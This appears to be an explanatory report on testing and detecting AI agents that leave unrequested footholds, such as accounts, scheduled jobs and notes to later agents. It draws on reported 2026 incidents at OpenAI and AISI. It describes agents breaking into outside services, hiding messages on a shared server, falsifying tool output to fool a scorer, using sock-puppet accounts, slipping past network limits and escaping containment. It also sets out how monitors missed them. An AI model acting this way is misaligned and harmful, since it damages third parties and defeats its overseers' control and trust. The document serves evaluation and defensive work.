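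The rule is quite good by most standards, catching 90 per cent of the bad footholds and wrongly flagging only about 5 per cent of the other sessions. But there are so many more of those other sessions that the false alarms far outnumber the real ones. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would spend about 85 hours finding nine bad footholds, and might stop reading the alerts carefully after the first hundred false alarms.

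A test can fail to reveal this problem at all. The next table applies the same rule, with the same two error rates, to an invented test that provokes footholds in half its sessions.

| | Ordinary work | Test that provokes footholds |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Sessions with an unwanted foothold | 10 | 500 |
| Unwanted footholds caught | 9 | 450 |
| Legitimate changes flagged | 500 | 25 |
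| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 94.7% |

The 94.7 per cent figure is true, but a company could learn almost nothing about its own alerts from that figure alone. The 90 and 5 per cent rates apply better to the company if the legitimate work in the test resembles its own.

Requiring more evidence before raising an alert is a better way to tune the rule than exempting the agent's account. The exemption would be quickest, but it would remove all 9 real alarms along with the 500 false ones, and it is the kind of trust Elastic warns against. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* has a framework for using such evidence, including context and other techniques that occur alongside an ambiguous one, to infer malicious intent. For example, a new job is more suspicious if the same session also searched for passwords and contacted an unknown website.

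This should help with hijacked agents and human intruders, because they tend to do other suspicious things. It may not help with the agent that adds a nightly job so that the sales report looks right. That agent does nothing else suspicious, and the server's logs don't normally record that the employee asked only for a repair.

### What set off the alerts in 2026

In both incidents, monitoring picked up other activity, and people found the footholds while investigating it. Neither OpenAI nor AISI reports that creating a foothold triggered an alert.

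| Alert | What set it off | A foothold already in place | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections for openings | An administrator account, created the day before | Responders investigated, but let the run continue. |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Monitoring, after the package server failed | The account and the plugins | Responders took the server offline and revoked credentials. |
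| OpenAI, 19 July | Unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and access | Key material left by earlier agents | Responders stopped the runs and removed the footholds they knew of. |
| AISI, 28 July | Data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from | Accounts and instructions on GitHub | Staff stopped every run within an hour. |

The monitoring worked on 27 June, and OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym. They also worked out that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They already had enough information to see that something was wrong, so a better detection rule would probably have changed little unless it had also led them to take the problem seriously.

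By contrast, OpenAI describes no alert about the new administrator account, and responders found it only on 5 July, nine days after an agent had created it. They might not have found it even then if the agents had used the server less heavily, since an agent that created one account and left would not have caused an outage.

OpenAI's response on 5 July dealt with the account, the plugins and the weaknesses that it knew about. It did less about the agents' habit of leaving messages for one another, because the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand that the messages mattered. Yet another team at the company had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, around 26 May, and on-call staff had seen the board again in June. No detection rule could have fixed this failure to pass information on. Cybersecurity tests resumed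 on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

The period after 8 July looks more like a failure of detection. OpenAI reports no alert of its own while agents were breaking into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. A separate set of actions against OpenAI's internal systems triggered the alert that finally led to a full response. OpenAI still did not connect the two events until 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company.

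According to Elastic, Hugging Face found the intrusion by using language models to sort its own security records and connect signals that individual rules might have left scattered. This suggests that combining weak evidence can work, at least for an intrusion with thousands of actions, but a single unrequested job leaves much less evidence to combine.

AISI acted faster than OpenAI had in June. Its team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the malicious change the agent had proposed on GitHub. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the test. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If it could have reached the site directly, this alert might never have appeared, though the abandoned accounts would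 have been just as useful to later agents. AISI later established the full extent of the behaviour by combining automated transcript searches with expert review.

Tests of security products already distinguish between recording an action and recognising that it is hostile. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) explains that MITRE's yearly evaluations credit a product with "telemetry coverage" when it records a step in an attack, and with "analytic coverage" when it also provides context, such as what the attacker was trying to do. The events at OpenAI show the need for a third measure, whether anyone acted on the alert, because a team with perfect scores on the first two could still have let the run continue on 27 June.

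OpenAI has since tested "auto-review", a system it offers to users of its coding tool, on records of the incident. Before an agent takes an action that needs special permission, a second model checks that action. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it would also have flagged, so readers can't calculate its precision. The system also relies on the second model recognising danger, so it could miss a foothold that looks harmless, such as a scheduled job for a sales report.

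### What a test can borrow

Unlike a company's security team, testers wrote the task and know what the agent was supposed to change. That knowledge removes much of the ambiguity behind the 500 false alarms, so rules that would be too noisy for daily use can be practical in a test.

ATT&CK's data components are probably the most useful part to borrow, since they list events for testers to record, including new jobs, services, accounts and containers, and changed files. The records should come from the computer or the service rather than from the agent's tool output, because agents in the July incident falsified some of that output. OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed with records of tool use affected the logs that reached its graders and monitors.

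Published rules can then help testers score sessions. Sigma, a public collection that works with many security products, had 2,195 labelled rules in the 2022 snapshot and covered 79 per cent of techniques, more than any of the commercial products. Testers could run such rules over the records from every session and have a person check each match. They should count underlying changes rather than alerts, since one job may trigger several rules. They should also ignore the rules' tactic labels, because these differ so much between products.

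A session with no alerts is much weaker evidence. In the invented example, 9,491 sessions produced no alert, and one of them had an unwanted foothold. That is a rate of about 0.01 per cent, which sounds reassuring, but it is low mainly because footholds were rare to begin with. Without the rule, the rate was 0.1 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions with a foothold, *r* the share of footholds that the rule catches, and *f* the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags, then

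chance of a foothold after no alert = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

When no rule looks for a kind of foothold, *r* and *f* are both zero and the answer is just *p*, so the lack of an alert gives the testers no information. A line in an agent's memory or a note to another agent would often fall into this group.

A rule can also miss a foothold it is meant to catch. It may detect only two of the eight ways to create a job, and the agent may have used one of the others. The tester may not have collected the right log, or someone may have excluded the agent's account from the rule months ago. The foothold may also be on a system the tester doesn't control, as AISI's were on GitHub. In that case, the tester's own logs would show at most some network traffic.

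## How is a red-team exercise for agent persistence designed?

A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to test its defences. Much of what red teams do also applies to testing whether an AI agent leaves footholds. The main difference is that a human red team knows it is supposed to attack, whereas testers who want to know what an agent does unasked can't tell it to create a foothold such as a nightly job.

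### The usual stages

Before an exercise, the red team and the organisation agree in writing on a scope and rules of engagement. The scope lists the systems the team may attack. The rules cover what the team may do to those systems, whom to call if something breaks, and who can stop the exercise. A company might put its sales server in scope but forbid any change to the sales figures.

Many exercises start from assumed access. The company gives the red team an ordinary account inside the network, as though an earlier break-in had succeeded, so the team can spend its time on what happens next. CyberPersistBench starts its tasks the same way.

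In adversary emulation, the team copies a particular attacker. An emulation plan sets out that attacker's known behaviour step by step, usually with ATT&CK labels. If the attacker stays on a machine by using scheduled jobs, the plan includes a step that creates one.

The red team logs every account, file and job it creates so that defenders can tell its work from a real intruder's. The team also uses the log to remove everything afterwards, since an intruder could use a forgotten test account to get into the company. In the final review, the two sides compare the log with the alerts to find which steps the defenders missed.

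### Scripted attacks

MITRE's free tool Caldera automates much of this. A tester installs a small program on each target machine, and a central server sends it actions from an attacker's profile. (Caldera's term for this program is "agent", but it is not an AI agent.) The actions have ATT&CK labels, and many come with a matching clean-up action. Caldera can choose its next action based on the results of earlier ones, but only from actions already written.

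MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations use scripted attacks to test commercial security products. MITRE (2025) released the results of the 2025 round on 10 December that year. Eleven companies took part, according to SecurityWeek (2025), and faced two scenarios. One imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and was the first in the series to include attacks on cloud systems. The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group. A 2026 round was under way by May, when the security company Field Effect (2026) announced it was taking part.

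Persistence is one stage of these attacks, which Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) describes as running from first access to final damage. The 2025 round had 16 steps and 90 sub-steps. Sophos, a participant, reports that its product earned the highest detection rating, which requires identifying the technique, on 86 of the 90 sub-steps. That is a strong result, but MITRE chose the sub-steps, so it doesn't show how the product would handle a foothold outside MITRE's plan.

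MITRE doesn't judge which outcomes are better, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results. The evaluations score products, so they don't measure whether a company's own staff would act on an alert. They do check for false alarms, and in one test three products blocked harmless activity. MITRE dropped another test, in which an attacker changed a login system's trust settings, because malicious action was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. The testers had this difficulty even though they had written the attack themselves, and the nightly job presents much the same problem.

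### Leaving the agent a choice

In an emulation plan, the red team creates the scheduled job and checks whether the defenders notice it. A propensity test checks whether the agent creates the job without being told to. If the tester's script included a step for creating it, the test would measure only whether the agent followed the script. Testers can therefore use ATT&CK to label the job afterwards, but not to script the agent's steps beforehand.

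| Established practice | With a human red team | In a test of what an agent does unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The team reads the list of permitted systems and keeps to it. | The agent may not have the list or may ignore it, so technical barriers have to enforce it. |
| Rules of engagement | Written rules limit the harm and are part of the job. | Rules in the prompt may change the behaviour that the testers want to measure. |
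| Assumed access | It saves the work of breaking in. | It is the normal situation, because a working agent already has access. |
| Emulation plan | It sets out the attack in advance. | It can't direct the agent, but a scripted attack can check that the testers' logging works. |
| Clean-up | The team works from its own log. | Testers have to search, because the agent's record may be incomplete or false. |
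| Review | The team can explain its choices. | The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. |

Rules of engagement are the hardest part to transfer. A prompt that forbids scheduled jobs tests whether the agent obeys an explicit rule, while a prompt that doesn't mention them tests what the agent assumes it may do. The second test is closer to the case of the employee who types only "fix the report", but it is riskier to run, as AISI found in July 2026.

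### The design of AISI's test

AISI wanted to compare two simulated networks and find out what seven models could do on them, rather than measure propensity. It therefore gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. AISI describes both as common practice in tests of advanced models.

The programmer Simon Willison considered the attacks on real targets unsurprising under those two conditions, but AISI did not anticipate their extent or severity. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI is still auditing past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour, so the earlier models may have behaved worse than that judgement suggests.

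In a number of runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended task. This would be a serious flaw in any test of unrequested behaviour, because a well-behaved agent could only give up. The error doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

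OpenAI had a similar problem when it unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. On 8 May, before the first message-board note, the agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It attacked the package server to get internet access but failed, and accidentally left a file there. In ExploitGym, a task that no model has ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as any other task. This may be partly because agents that can't finish have longer to look around.

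AISI's agents also weren't told what was prohibited on the internet, according to a passage in AISI's technical report quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It was also unclear which targets were in scope. In the most serious case, according to the technical report, the agent searched the internet for keywords from the exercise's setting, found a real software project, and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. A human red team could have checked the project against its list of permitted targets.

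Finally, AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, so nobody could step in. The last safeguards were the maintainer who refused the malicious code and a member of the public who suspected it and opened it in an isolated environment. Neither had agreed to take part. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI didn't vary these conditions one at a time, so its runs can't show how much each contributed. It draws three lessons for itself and other testers:

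- **Internet access:** Testers should have to justify it each time. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its simulated networks.
- **Monitoring:** It should run during the test and be able to flag or block actions outside the scope.
- **Evaluation design:** Testers should assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and limit in advance what it could do. AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works.

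Because the leftovers were on a public website, AISI worked with GitHub to remove them and to notify the users the agent had contacted. For the review, AISI plans an independent investigation by METR as well as its own.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI has made similar changes on a larger scale. High-risk code in its research environment must now run inside isolated virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI also removed the shared package server, which had been the agents' main route out and the place where they left things for one another.

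OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The rule about pausing may matter as much as the earlier alert, because responders had investigated the agents' activity in June and let the run continue.

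Despite the first changes, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed.

OpenAI now also has its strongest models attack its containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, groups the models' findings into escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. This is closer to a traditional red-team exercise than to a propensity test, because the models are supposed to attack. The exercise can show whether an agent could leave a note for the next run, but not how often an agent would do so.

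Other changes resemble rules of engagement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI is also reviewing how outside organisations test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

### What can 100 clean runs show?

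Suppose testers run the report-fixing agent 100 times, each time on a fresh server, and find no unrequested footholds. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of one clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* independent clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a completely clean test would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

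*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 runs, the limit is about 3 per cent. The true rate may well be zero, but if it were 3 per cent, testers would still get 100 clean runs about one time in 20. The next table gives the exact limits, since the approximation is poor for very small tests.

| Independent clean runs | Upper limit on the true rate | Footholds this would allow in 10,000 sessions |
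|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 2,800 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The last row matches the invented company whose agents left 10 unwanted footholds in 10,000 sessions. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would find no footholds about 90 per cent of the time.

Five of the seven models AISI tested took no unsanctioned action, but the test was also too small to establish that any one of them was safer than Mythos 5. The five had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided the runs evenly. Nine runs without an unsanctioned action are compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent, which is more than the 21 per cent observed for Mythos 5.

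The rule also depends on testers finding every foothold. If they find only a share *r* of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*rn*). For 100 clean runs, missing half the footholds would raise the limit from 3 to 6 per cent.

### When one run affects the next

The rule of three requires independent runs, but in both incidents agents used what earlier agents had left, and the runs after that were no longer independent. At AISI, this happened through GitHub. CyberScoop describes GPT-5.6 Sol trying to recover accounts with GitHub tokens left by another agent, apparently in the single Sol run that AISI counted. If so, Sol's rate of one run in 35 partly depends on what the other agent did, and might have been zero if AISI had tested Sol alone.

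A test that finds no footholds can be misleading when agents share a server, because one agent's foothold can make later agents more likely to leave their own. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a foothold on a clean server, but a 1 in 2 chance if an earlier agent has already left one. A test of 100 runs would probably find nothing, and the rule of three would correctly put the chance of a *first* foothold below 3 per cent. But if a company then ran 10,000 sessions on one server without cleaning it, the first foothold would appear after about 1,000 sessions on average. About half of the remaining 9,000 sessions would add another, so the overall rate would be around 45 per cent.

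It can also be a mistake to treat runs on a shared server as independent. If 40 of 100 such runs leave footholds, one agent may have found the method and the other 39 copied it. Statisticians usually treat a group of runs that can influence one another as a single observation. By that standard, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board are closer to one observation than to 1,200.

Resetting everything between runs makes them independent again, but the reset has to cover any shared service or public website the agents can write to. A full reset also prevents testers from seeing what an agent does when it finds a leftover account, which was an important part of both incidents. A test on a shared server without resets can show this, but its runs aren't independent.

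### Do agents behave differently when they suspect a test?

An agent that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks the systems it is acting on aren't real. Some evidence from 2026 supports each possibility.

OpenAI's agents knew they were working on a benchmark, since they looked for its solutions, but they still attacked a real company. Knowing about the benchmark did affect what they hid. They tampered with their outputs to fool the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. An agent may therefore know it is being tested and still be wrong about who is checking or whether its targets are real.

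AISI can't say how far its agents thought the scenario was fictional, and says its analysis has so far given a mixed picture. In the most serious case, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting support from a second account, so that the comment would look independent. It evidently expected somebody to read the comments, but an agent playing along with a fictional scenario might have taken the same care.

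An agent's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, as Anthropic found when it reconsidered its models' statements that they were in a simulation. If an agent benefits from believing that a server is fake, its saying so is poor evidence of what it would do on a real one.

Comparing the same model in different settings is more informative, but the results can still be ambiguous. For example, OpenAI found that a production harness and system prompt can sharply reduce attacks on infrastructure. The agent may have taken the production setting for real work, or it may have been influenced by OpenAI's production prompts for its coding tool, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

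In the sales report test, an agent's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the result in either direction. An agent that notices an almost empty server with one broken script might add the nightly job because no real company could be affected, or leave it out because an unrequested job looks like what the testers want to catch. Testers can make the server more convincing by adding live services and real accounts, but these also give the agent more ways to do harm outside the test. AISI still wants realistic evaluations, and hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of that realism without the open internet.
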